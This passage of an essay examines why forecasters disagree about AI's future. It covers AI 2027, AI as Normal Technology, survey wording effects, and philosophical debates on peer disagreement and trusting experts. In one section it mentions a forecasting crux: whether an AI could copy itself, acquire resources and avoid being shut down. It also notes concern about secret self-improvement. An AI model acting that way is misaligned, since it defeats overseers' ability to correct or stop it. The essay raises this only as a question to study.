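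The scenario in *AI 2027* also doesn't depend on hospitals adopting AI quickly. The adopters that matter most in it are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore be right about slow adoption in most of the economy without refuting the scenario. To refute it, they would also need to be right that AI developed inside a few organisations can't get around the limits outside them.

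### What both teams endorsed

In November 2025 most of the authors published a joint article in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft. The article grew out of a two-day workshop in July, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

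Much of the agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", which they use for AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. Both teams think AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. They agree that:

- AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including ARC-AGI-3.
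- AI might still fail at simple jobs in 2029, such as reliably booking a flight to Paris on an ordinary website.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet.

They also agree that training AI to behave as people intend is an unsolved problem, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that independent auditors should regularly test the most advanced models. They think a secret burst of self-improvement would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

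Some of this agreement is fairly weak. The *AI 2027* forecasters only narrowly agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. Their medians at the time were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Thomas Larsen, up from 2028, 2031 and 2031 in April. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, expect humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

The two teams' agreement about the near term makes their larger dispute harder to settle. When GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with one of its two harnesses, neither team had much reason to move towards the other's view, because both had expected scores like this fairly soon. The same goes for an agent that fails to book a flight. Evidence favours one account only if it is more likely under that account than under the other. When the two teams published the article, they were still trying to devise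 measures that could provide such evidence.

### Is there a middle ground?

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a position between the two accounts makes sense, though many people have tried to find one. They see each account as a worldview with its own assumptions, vocabulary and way of interpreting evidence, so someone who picks pieces from both may end up with an inconsistent mixture. They write that if their own view is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly.

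They give self-improvement as an example of how the two sides talk past each other. The blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, considers it a crux, meaning a question whose answer would change someone's mind about the larger dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor do not, because they think the external limits would remain. But they also admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens, so it sounds like at least a small crux for them too.

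Narayanan and Kapoor have a point about mixing the accounts. If one implies that AI will transform the economy in 2030 and the other in 2070, the average is 2050, a date neither supports. But a reader can still give the first account a 30% chance of being right and the second 70%. Those beliefs are consistent, and a government could use them to prepare for both outcomes.

An expert can also hold a coherent view that belongs to neither team. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 27 November 2026). The host, Dwarkesh Patel, found that they agreed on more than he had expected. They differed mainly over the chance of a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of computing power and so makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil put the chance of this happening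 in the next three years at 10% to 20%, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%.

Kokotajlo said AI companies were slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak for high confidence in a singularity. His median for full automation was 2040, although he expected AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and fold laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. Someone can consistently hold both a median of 2040 and a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 if their distribution has a lot of probability early and a long tail.

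They also disagreed about how AIs would treat us once they became far more numerous and capable than people. Neither man disputed that current models mostly seem quite nice, but they differed on how much one can infer from this about much more powerful systems.

This dispute is small compared with many about AI. Moving from 20% to 50% requires evidence that is four times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false, and moving from 10% to 50% requires evidence that is nine times as likely. Both thought the situation was serious enough to need a plan. Erdil's view had also changed a lot. An earlier episode of Patel's podcast, with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, had a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades".

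Erdil also contrasted his view with that of Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance, if nothing slows AI down, of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year. Someone who expects a slowdown could accept that estimate and still think this outcome much less likely.

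### An experiment in getting opponents to agree

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, tested whether long discussion could close a gap of this kind. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify what they disagree about and what evidence would bear on the dispute. They recruited 11 experts on AI and its risks who were concerned about AI, and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records on shorter-term questions.

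The participants spent about eight weeks in 2023 reading, debating and forecasting. The main question was how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a similarly drastic collapse, by 2100. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

The researchers also asked participants for cruxes that would be settled by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers estimated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 5% of the gap, or roughly 1 percentage point out of 20.

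Bayes' theorem helps explain why even a good crux does so little to narrow the disagreement. Suppose a finding is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. It would raise the sceptics' forecast from 0.12% to about 1.2% and the concerned group's from 20% to about 71%, making the gap much larger. To reach even 20%, the sceptics would need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, and nobody suggested a test for 2030 that could provide it. A reassuring finding would shrink the gap, almost entirely by lowering the concerned group's forecast.

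The researchers found little sign that the participants had misunderstood each other or failed to engage. Differences in what they expected by 2030 also explained little of the dispute. Their long-term expectations differed far more, and there was some evidence that their worldviews differed on matters beyond AI. The sceptics tended to think that people would have time to respond to problems as they arose.

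The groups' forecasts were much closer on a broader question, which covered the next thousand years and included a large fall in population or very low well-being as well as extinction. The sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. "Sceptic" is a misleading label for someone who sees a 30% chance of such severe harm. The broader question changed both the period and the range of outcomes, so it isn't clear which change mattered more.

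The study had only 22 participants, who were chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how common their views are. Its two groups also differed in profession as well as opinion. Their failure to converge is still informative, because they had far more time and help than most people who argue about AI.

### What public arguments disagree about

In *Why They Disagree*, first released in December 2025 and since revised, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) study the same problem without bringing anyone together. They used language models to analyse what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast said about the effects of AI between April 2018 and March 2026. The models broke each argument into premises and labelled them as claims about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones on the same topic and looked for premises that contradicted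 each other.

On existential risk, the researchers compared 9,182 pairs and classified 82% as having incompatible conclusions. The table shows the root conflicts for this topic and for jobs. A root conflict is one that would remain even if the other conflicts in the pair were resolved. If people disputed every kind of premise equally often, each kind's share of conflicts would match its share of premises.

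| Kind of claim | Existential risk: conflicts | Existential risk: premises | Jobs: conflicts | Jobs: premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40% | 29% | 38% | 29% |
| Forecasts | 26% | 11% | 48% | 19% |
| Current facts | 19% | 39% | 8% | 34% |
| Values | 11% | 17% | 7% | 16% |

The guests talked a lot about current facts but seldom contradicted each other about them. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually enough for people to develop countermeasures, while Yampolskiy thinks existential risks allow no second chance.

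Disagreements about a third topic, AI's effect on human relationships, looked different. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded a company that makes AI companions, gave evidence that they can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute this evidence but questioned whether a relationship with a machine could be as good as one with a person. Conflicts about values and definitions were somewhat more common than expected on this topic, though the sample was too small for either difference to be statistically significant.

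The results for forecasts don't explain much, because people who disagree about the future naturally make different forecasts. The conflicts about causes are more useful, because they show where someone might look for evidence.

The low share of factual conflicts also doesn't show that the guests relied on the same evidence, because the method counts a conflict only when two people make incompatible claims about the same thing. An optimist who cites past technologies that created jobs and a pessimist who cites AI's latest exam results may never contradict each other on a fact, even though each ignores the other's evidence. Many guests also didn't have access to the same evidence. The comparison on jobs pairs Sam Altman with the investor Ray Dalio, who gave his interview in 2019, three years before ChatGPT.

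Two people reviewed 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. Their review covered the extraction, but finding and classifying the conflicts afterwards also depended on language models. The main result is believable partly because the Forecasting Research Institute's very different study also found that causal models and long-term forecasts mattered more than values.

### The wording of the question

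Some of the difference between published forecasts has nothing to do with either evidence or worldview. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. AI Impacts randomly assigned the respondents to one of two descriptions of full automation:

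- **High-level machine intelligence:** machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers without help.
- **Full automation of labour:** machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than human workers without help.

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Both questions asked what would be feasible, not what people would adopt. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too, and it makes little sense to expect the second milestone 69 years after the first. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the gap is very unlikely to come from one group being more optimistic about AI.

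Respondents asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, which may have brought more obstacles to mind. Respondents who gave the probability that an event would happen by a given year also tended to forecast later dates than those who named the year by which it would reach a given probability.

These effects are large compared with real changes of opinion. In AI Impacts' survey a year earlier, the dates were 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. The forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier during the year in which ChatGPT became famous, but it was still 69 years before the one for occupations.

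The survey's questions about catastrophe had a similar problem. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. When a differently worded question asked about the chance of this happening because humans could not control advanced AI, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability should be no higher than the first.

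Comparisons between individual experts need the same care. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil expects full automation in 2040, but these dates answer different questions, because machines that outperform any human expert at research might still be unable to do every physical job. Their probabilities of an explosion in AI capabilities before 2029, about 20% and over 50%, are a better guide to how much they disagree than the 13-year gap between the dates.

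## What should equally competent judges do when they disagree?

Once two people know they are answering the same question, they still have to decide what to make of each other's answers. Philosophers usually study this problem in cases much simpler than AI. The best known comes from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007). Five friends agree to split a restaurant bill evenly and leave a 20% tip. Two of them work out the shares in their heads. One becomes confident that each person owes $43, and the other that each owes $45. The two have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right as often as the other. Tonight, neither is more tired, has drunk more wine or feels less sure than usual.

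Christensen thinks that each should now treat the two answers as about equally likely. This holds even if both are good at arithmetic. Suppose each gets the share right at 99% of dinners, and their mistakes are independent. Over 10,000 dinners, the first person will be the only one wrong about 99 times, the second will be the only one wrong about 99 times, and both will be wrong about once. So however rarely they disagree, each is right only about half the time when they do.

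### What makes someone a peer

Philosophers call the two diners epistemic peers, but they define the term differently. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, mentions Thomas Kelly's definition, under which peers are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments on the question and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. For Elga, you count a friend as your peer about a claim if you think, before working it out, that the two of you are equally likely to be mistaken if you disagree.

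Someone can be my peer by Kelly's definition but not by Elga's. For example, a colleague may be as clever, careful and well informed as I am, but I may still expect her to be wrong whenever we disagree about politics. Matheson, in *Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, links the two ideas by saying that peers are in an equally good position to judge the question, and so are equally likely to be right about it.

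Exact peers are probably rare, as King (2012) suggests in *Disagreement*. But Christensen's argument doesn't need exact equality, because a different answer from someone slightly worse at arithmetic is still a reason for doubt, and one from someone slightly better is a strong reason. If the second diner were right at 99% of dinners and the first at 98%, the second would be right in about two thirds of their disagreements.

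### The case for moving

Conciliationism is the view that people who learn that a peer disagrees with them should move their belief substantially towards the peer's. Elga defends a strict version, the equal weight view, on which people should give their own conclusion no more weight than a peer's. Suppose a meteorologist puts the chance of rain at 55%, and an equally good colleague with the same data puts it at 45%. On this view, both should move to about 50%.

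The main premise is that one may not discount the other person because of the disagreement itself. The first meteorologist can't argue that since the data support 55% and her colleague said 45%, he must have made the mistake. He could use the same argument against her. Christensen (2011), in *Disagreement, question-begging and epistemic self-criticism*, states more generally that one must assess the other person's credentials independently of one's own initial reasoning about the disputed matter. The meteorologist may still discount her colleague's forecast because he looked exhausted or has a poor record.

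Christensen supports the premise by arguing that the two would have agreed beforehand that, if they reached different conclusions, each was equally likely to be wrong. Both also knew that they would still find their own reasoning convincing. So when she disagrees with him and finds her own reasoning convincing, she has learned nothing that favours her side.

Elga adds that the alternative would make it absurdly easy for me to conclude that I am the better judge. Suppose I were entitled to be 70% confident that I am right whenever a peer and I disagree. After 100 disagreements, I could conclude that I had been right in about 70 and was clearly the better judge, without checking a single answer. My peer could use the same disagreements to reach the opposite conclusion.

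Conciliationists have to explain what to do about absurd answers. If the friend says that everyone owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, nobody thinks the diners should split the difference. Christensen points out that checking that no share exceeds the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and that the friend has evidently not done this. Elga, discussing a similar case, says we would have agreed in advance that if a friend's answer ever struck us as insane, the friend was probably wrong. Both explanations are consistent with the premise, since neither relies on the calculation that led to $43.

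### The original evidence still counts

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, gives a simpler explanation. The diners know the total, which is such strong evidence against a $450 share that one friend's opinion can't outweigh it. He thinks the equal weight view mistakenly ignores this kind of evidence.

Suppose two people study the same evidence about a hypothesis. One becomes 80% confident in it and the other 20%, and the evidence in fact supports 20%. According to the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that the person who read the evidence correctly should have to move as far as the person who misread it. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 30%, but both people misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%. They compare notes and settle on 80%. The equal weight view seems to make 80% the reasonable belief, even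 though its only basis is two misreadings of the evidence.

Kelly's earlier view was closer to a pure steadfast view, on which one may sometimes keep one's belief after learning that a peer disagrees. In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), he held that what each person may reasonably believe typically depends on who actually judged the evidence correctly. He now thinks that even the person who judged it correctly should usually become a little less confident. If a mathematician proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time, each of them might independently declare it unsound. Even if the proof is sound, she would be unreasonable to remain practically certain after the whole profession had rejected it, so the first colleague's verdict must have given her some reason for doubt.

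Cohen (2013) argues in *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* that keeping one's belief unchanged when an equally competent judge disagrees is very hard to defend if belief is a matter of degree, because it means not lowering one's confidence even slightly. It may seem acceptable when we treat belief as all or nothing.

Kelly now holds the total evidence view, according to which what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the original evidence and how peers responded to it. Their responses are higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether one has judged the original evidence well. In the 80% and 20% case, both people should end up somewhere above 20% but below 50%. Kelly gives no formula for the exact figure, because it depends on how strong each kind of evidence is. Peers' opinions matter more as the number of peers grows, if they reached those opinions independently.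 If a thousand people believe something because the same teacher told them, their agreement adds little to the teacher's own opinion.

Christensen agrees that only one of the two people misread the evidence, but neither of them knows which one. Kelly replies that a difference can matter to what is reasonable even when the people involved find it hard to see.

Kelly seems right about how an onlooker who knows the answer should judge the two people, but this doesn't help them much. If we advise people to change their views less when they have read the evidence correctly, both will think the advice applies to them. Equal weight is therefore the better advice in the restaurant case. Kelly's view is more useful when the evidence is strong and people can go back to it, as the mathematician can by rechecking her proof line by line.

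Part of this dispute is about higher-order evidence in general. *More Hope for Conciliationism* argues that philosophers have not yet settled whether evidence of our own mistakes should change what we believe about the original question, but that if it should, conciliationism probably follows.

### Does evidence support only one degree of belief?

Uniqueness is the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one degree of belief in any claim. Permissivists deny this. If uniqueness is true and two people with the same evidence have different beliefs, at least one of them has made a mistake in responding to it. If permissivism is true, both may be perfectly reasonable, and it is less clear why either should change their belief.

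Christensen has a good argument for uniqueness. Two doctors examine a very ill patient and find two possible diagnoses. Diagnosis A is simpler, and diagnosis B fits the data a little better. The first doctor cares more about simplicity and is 65% confident in A, while the second cares more about fit and is 65% confident in B. The treatment for A is excruciating. It would be very strange for the first doctor to order it because she happens to favor A, while saying that her colleague's opinion is just as well supported as hers. If both ways of weighing the evidence are equally accurate in general, she has no reason to think hers is right this time. If hers is more accurate, it's hard to see why she should call the other equally rational.

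The best argument for permissivism is that uniqueness is too strict. If 70% is the right degree of belief, even 69% is a mistake. Kelly notes that for a Bayesian, uniqueness means there is exactly one rational set of starting probabilities. Bayes' theorem shows how to revise a starting probability of 10% or 50%, but not which of them to start with. Many Bayesians accept any coherent starting point. Even those who rule some out as unreasonable usually don't believe that only one is reasonable.

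Christensen can avoid some of this false precision by saying that the uniquely rational attitude is sometimes a range, such as 60% to 75%, instead of a single number. But a permissivist can ask why the range should stop at 75% and not at 76%.

A mild permissivism would make little difference to the main dispute. Suppose the evidence about the patient permits any confidence in diagnosis A from 60% to 70%. Doctors at 62% and 68% could both keep their estimates. But doctors at 65% and 35% can't both be in that range, and neither can simply assume that the other is the one outside it. Christensen therefore thinks that large disagreements call for revision even if uniqueness is false. Kelly rejects uniqueness but grants it for the sake of argument when he attacks the equal weight view.

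Uniqueness matters much more to the dispute if permissivism is extreme. If almost any coherent starting point is rational, two people can disagree for decades without either having made a mistake, and conciliationists lose their main reason for asking them to revise their views.

### Does conciliationism undermine itself?

Conciliationism is itself a philosophical position, as Weatherson notes about the equal weight view, and many good philosophers reject it. Suppose a conciliationist is 90% confident in the equal weight view and meets an equally competent philosopher who is only 10% confident in it. By her own rule, she should drop to 50%, and she then no longer believes the rule that required the drop.

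This makes the view hard to follow, but it doesn't prove that it's false, because a theory can be true even when people have good reason to doubt it. At 50%, she still has to decide how to respond to the next disagreement but no longer trusts the rule she would have used.

Elga answered in *How to Disagree About How to Disagree* (2010), three years after his original paper. He accepts that a conciliatory rule covering every subject gives inconsistent advice, so he exempts disagreements about how to respond to disagreement. He compares the rule to a magazine that reviews both toasters and other magazines. If the magazine recommends one toaster but also recommends trusting a rival that prefers another, readers can't follow all of its advice. To be consistent, it has to rank its own recommendations above its rivals'. Elga thinks every fundamental rule for forming beliefs must likewise put its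 own advice first, so the exemption isn't special treatment for conciliationism.

The answer makes the rule consistent, but the exemption still looks hard to justify. Conciliationists ask us to move toward a peer's view because intelligent people make mistakes they can't detect, and philosophers writing about disagreement are surely at least as prone to such mistakes as friends splitting a bill.

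Christensen accepts the consequence instead. He wrote that he ought to become less confident if half of his philosophical peers remained unconvinced by his paper and the disagreement could be explained as well by his error as by theirs. He told 3:16 AM that he was significantly less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists accepted it. He also said he suspected he was a bit more confident than conciliationism allowed. Accepting the consequence is more honest than claiming an exemption, though it leaves him without a stable rule.

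Bogardus (2009) offers another defence of the equal weight view against the charge of self-defeat, based on a distinction between knowledge from reports and knowledge from direct acquaintance. The idea is attractive for a claim like 1 + 1 = 2, which most of us can simply see to be true. It is less convincing for a disputed theory, because critics of the equal weight view may feel they can simply see that the view is false.

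A steadfast view avoids the problem. In his earlier paper, Kelly admitted that he was unsettled when people he respected disagreed with him about disagreement, but he denied that this gave him a good reason to doubt his thesis. Stability alone is weak support for a view, however, because a rule of never listening to anyone would also be stable. Kelly's later total evidence view faces a weaker form of the problem, since it gives some weight to the opinions of peers who reject it.

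### When there is no neutral ground

A conciliationist could also deny that her critics are her peers on this subject, because she thinks they are wrong about evidence, rationality and much else. Elga gives a similar answer to a different objection, that the equal weight view would make us suspend judgement on almost everything controversial.

Elga imagines two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. To decide whether Beth is a peer, Ann has to set aside her own reasoning about abortion and ask who would be more likely to be right. But the two have also argued about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these questions, so she expects Beth to be wrong about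 abortion too. By his definition, Beth is not Ann's peer, and Ann doesn't have to give Beth's opinion the same weight as her own.

Beth could object that Ann is relying on opinions just as disputed as her opinion about abortion. Perhaps Ann should treat all of these questions as one disagreement and set aside her views on all of them. Elga replies that Ann would then have too little left to judge Beth by. Ann may know that Beth is good at mathematics, but whether mathematicians make good moral judges is itself part of what they dispute. There is no fact about how reliable Ann would think Beth was after setting so much aside, so the equal weight view gives no verdict.

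Elga takes this to show that Ann need not suspend judgement. That seems too generous to Ann, because if she has no neutral reason to count Beth as her equal, she has none to count Beth as her inferior either. Much depends on who has the burden of proof. Christensen thinks that anyone who wants to remain confident needs an independent reason to think the other side less reliable. He thinks philosophers often lack such a reason and should be less confident in their views. *What does determining that a disagreement is not a ‘peer disagreement’ mean?* supports Elga's view and argues that nobody can judge peerhood impartially.

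Elga's position risks encouraging people to listen only to their own side. He accepts that they will usually defer most to those who already share their views on related questions. But he insists that they should hear opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view requires much more deference than most people show.

The dispute between *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* looks more like Ann and Beth's than like the diners'. The two teams differ on several connected questions, and each could use these differences to discount the other. But they also agree on a good deal, and some of their disagreements are about what will happen within a few years, whereas Ann and Beth can't expect any result to show which of them is right about abortion.

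### When the evidence is different

So far, the people who disagree have mostly had the same evidence. Suppose instead that two doctors each think it 50% likely that a patient has an infection, and then each runs a different test. The first doctor's result is 4 times as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one, so she moves to 80%. For the second doctor's result, that ratio is 1.5, so he moves to 60%.

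If the doctors split the difference, they will settle on 70%. But if they share their results, and the tests' errors are independent, they should multiply the two ratios, which makes the odds of infection 6 to 1, or about 86%. Both results were evidence of infection, so the first doctor should become *more* confident after talking to a less confident colleague.

Kelly thinks that conciliationists have overlooked this difference in one of their favourite examples. Two people with equally good eyesight watch a close horse race. One sees Horse A win and the other sees Horse B win, and almost everyone agrees that both should now suspend judgement. The equal weight view gives this verdict, but so does the total evidence view. Each person began with different evidence, namely how the finish looked to them, and once they have told each other, their combined evidence favours neither horse.

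When people can't share their evidence, others have to rely on their conclusions instead. If the second doctor isn't allowed to reveal his test result, the first can still work out how strong it was from the second's move from 50% to 60%. This is harder for readers of METR's redacted report on Anthropic, because they know METR's conclusion but only roughly what its staff believed before seeing the evidence.

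## How can an outsider tell which experts to trust?

Most people who read about AI know too little to be the experts' epistemic peers. A member of parliament may hear one professor predict superintelligence by 2030 and another predict decades of ordinary progress. She can't split the difference between their views and her own, because she doesn't know enough for her own view to count. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether someone like her can have good reason to trust one expert more than the other while remaining a novice. Experts can test each other's claims against their own knowledge, but a novice has to look for other signs of reliability, much as a juror who didn't see the crime can ask whether a witness was there and has good eyesight.

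The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert must be blind. Goldman thinks it need not be, and lists five kinds of evidence a layperson might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and biases, and track records.

### Arguments

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for a novice to try to settle the technical question herself, because training gives experts a significant edge. But she can check some of what experts say. Goldman calls such claims exoteric, and the ones a novice can't assess esoteric. Whether AI research will soon run short of computing power is esoteric, but a novice can often check whether a study found what a speaker says it found, such as whether the 95% failure rate in the MIT study covered more than custom tools (it didn't). Someone who keeps getting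 the checkable claims wrong is probably no more careful with the others.

A novice can also watch how experts argue with each other. If one answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first knows more, even if the novice can't tell whether the answers are correct. He warns that quick and fluent replies are a much weaker sign, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are. This makes it harder to judge AI experts, because much of the public debate takes place on podcasts.

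Written exchanges are easier to judge. The AI Futures Project and *AI as Normal Technology* have answered many of each other's main points, and neither is obviously ahead by this test. The test is more useful for ruling out people who ignore their critics than for choosing between two careful teams.

### Agreement

Having more experts on one side is little reason to trust that side if they all got their belief from one person, as in Kelly's example of the teacher. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes.

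News stories about AI often repeat a single source. Suppose a testing group that is right 80% of the time reports that a new model can do a certain job. A reader who thought this 50% likely should now think it 80% likely. If nine journalists then repeat the report, and would have done so whether or not it was true, she should stay at 80%. If nine other groups had instead run equally good tests with independent errors, and all had reached the same answer, the odds that the model can do the job would be more than a million to one.

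A second opinion can add something without being fully independent. Goldman's test is whether the second person is more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Suppose one journalist phones some customers before publishing, and so passes on 90% of the group's true reports but only 45% of its false ones. Her article doubles the reader's odds that a report is true from 4:1 to 8:1, a probability of about 89%.

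Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that dependent opinions can sometimes add evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his argument with the example of a meteorologist. The people who repeat her forecasts may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging meteorologists. If so, their trust in her gives a novice some reason to trust her too.

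This seems right, but such followers can add only so much. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that the testing group is right 80% of the time or that it does no better than a coin toss. Its report should raise her confidence in what it says from 50% to only 65%. If a thousand sensible people had examined the group's record and decided to rely on it, she could become almost certain that the group is right 80% of the time, and her confidence in the report could rise to about 80%. More followers couldn't raise it above that, because the group would still be wrong a fifth of the time. The followers may also have relied on one another. Coady himself discusses information cascades, in which people copy earlier choices instead of using what they know, so a large crowd may reflect the judgement of its first few members.

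Jennifer Lackey replied in 2013 that it matters how someone depends on a source. If they do so autonomously, assessing the source's reliability and watching for contrary evidence, their agreement still adds support. Merely parroting the source adds none, but Lackey thinks we can explain this without a special rule about dependence, because someone who would believe anything the source said is irrational and so isn't a peer.

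Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, answers with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies anybody. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people tell it from how the birds strut. Both methods are 90% reliable, and everyone applies them correctly. Dawn judges a chicken to be female, and the millions judge it to be male. A bystander should consider the two answers about equally likely, because the millions all use the same method. Barnett concludes that an opinion adds nothing if one could have predicted it with certainty from an opinion already counted.

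His version is the most useful one for AI, where analysts often share a method without copying each other's conclusions. Ten people who each draw a line through METR's time horizons will arrive at similar dates, and if METR's tasks are unrepresentative, all ten will be wrong in the same way. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI. They consider this a stronger signal because the methods are independent. But the people who answer surveys, bet in markets and build models have all seen the same AI products improve, so the methods are only partly independent. Language models also did most of the drafting of the RAND study, under human direction, so other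 analysts who use the same models may share some of its blind spots.

### Credentials

Goldman sees credentials as another kind of agreement. When a university awards a doctorate, it certifies that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts that people already in the field consider basic. If those people are mistaken about the basics, the doctorate is worth less than it appears.

The larger problem with AI is that no credential covers the whole question. A doctorate in machine learning is good evidence that someone knows how to train a model. It is weaker evidence that they can predict what models will do in ten years, and weaker still that they know how quickly hospitals will adopt them. An economist may know more about adoption but less about the models.

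Researchers' forecasts about mathematics show that credentials are a weak guarantee of accuracy. Todd reports that a December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 people who had published at top AI conferences to predict when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026, although mathematicians may take years to validate the result fully. Williams reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, and others have since verified the proof.

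The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, did somewhat better. LEAP is a three-year series of surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The question was also easier to get right, because AI only had to help with a solution.

Mizrahi claims in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. If so, a credential doesn't protect experts from wishful thinking, though it still shows that they know things a novice doesn't. It therefore makes sense to ask machine-learning researchers about training and labour economists about jobs.

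### Interests and loyalties

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies with nonprofit sponsors but only 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Some of this gap may exist because companies sponsor more promising drugs. Either way, a reader learns little when a company-sponsored study doesn't reach an unfavourable conclusion, since 95% don't, and would learn much more from one that did.

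The same reasoning applies to everyone who argues about AI. Companies that sell AI gain when customers and investors expect rapid progress. Safety researchers may find it easier to get grants and jobs if donors think the danger is urgent, and evaluators such as METR need access to the laboratories they assess. Sceptics have audiences, book sales and academic reputations to protect, and some work on approaches that compete with language models for funding. Anyone who has spent years publicly predicting doom, abundance or a bursting bubble will find it embarrassing to retract the prediction.

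In one dispute about AI forecasters, the sceptical side has a commercial interest. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* argues that AI has probably caught up. Good Judgment, a company that sells human superforecasters' predictions, disputes this in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). It reports that on questions taken from prediction markets, the best AI had a Brier score of 0.059 and the superforecasters 0.039. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better, and the AI's error was about 50% larger. Good Judgment adds that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters' median in March 2026, but only one still did in April.

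The company's interest is a reason to check these figures, but it doesn't make them wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute also warns that its results may change as more outcomes become known, and it thinks they fit parity better than an AI lead.

Loyalty to a group can bias an expert, and can be harder to spot than a financial interest. Goldman worries about biases that affect a whole field, because a novice who asks another expert in the field for a second opinion will meet the same bias. Williams writes that many people in AI safety, and in the overlapping rationalist and effective altruist communities, have "coalesced around" the view that AI will soon improve itself, become superintelligent and transform the world. People in such a community tend to read the same writers, and someone who changes their mind may lose friends. An academic whose colleagues all dismiss superintelligence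 as marketing is under similar pressure. A novice should therefore give agreement within either group less weight than agreement among the same number of people who judged independently.

Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance*, asks what a novice should do when all the experts may be biased. One option is to look for agreement between people whose interests conflict. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* give different accounts of AI progress, but most of their authors signed a joint list of claims. Each team had a reputation tied to its own account, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the same list from either team alone.

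### Track records

Goldman thinks an expert's past success may be a novice's best evidence. Very few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on the day anyone there will be able to check. If someone keeps predicting eclipses correctly, a novice can infer, without learning any astronomy, that they know something. Many forecasts about AI become just as easy to check within a year or two.

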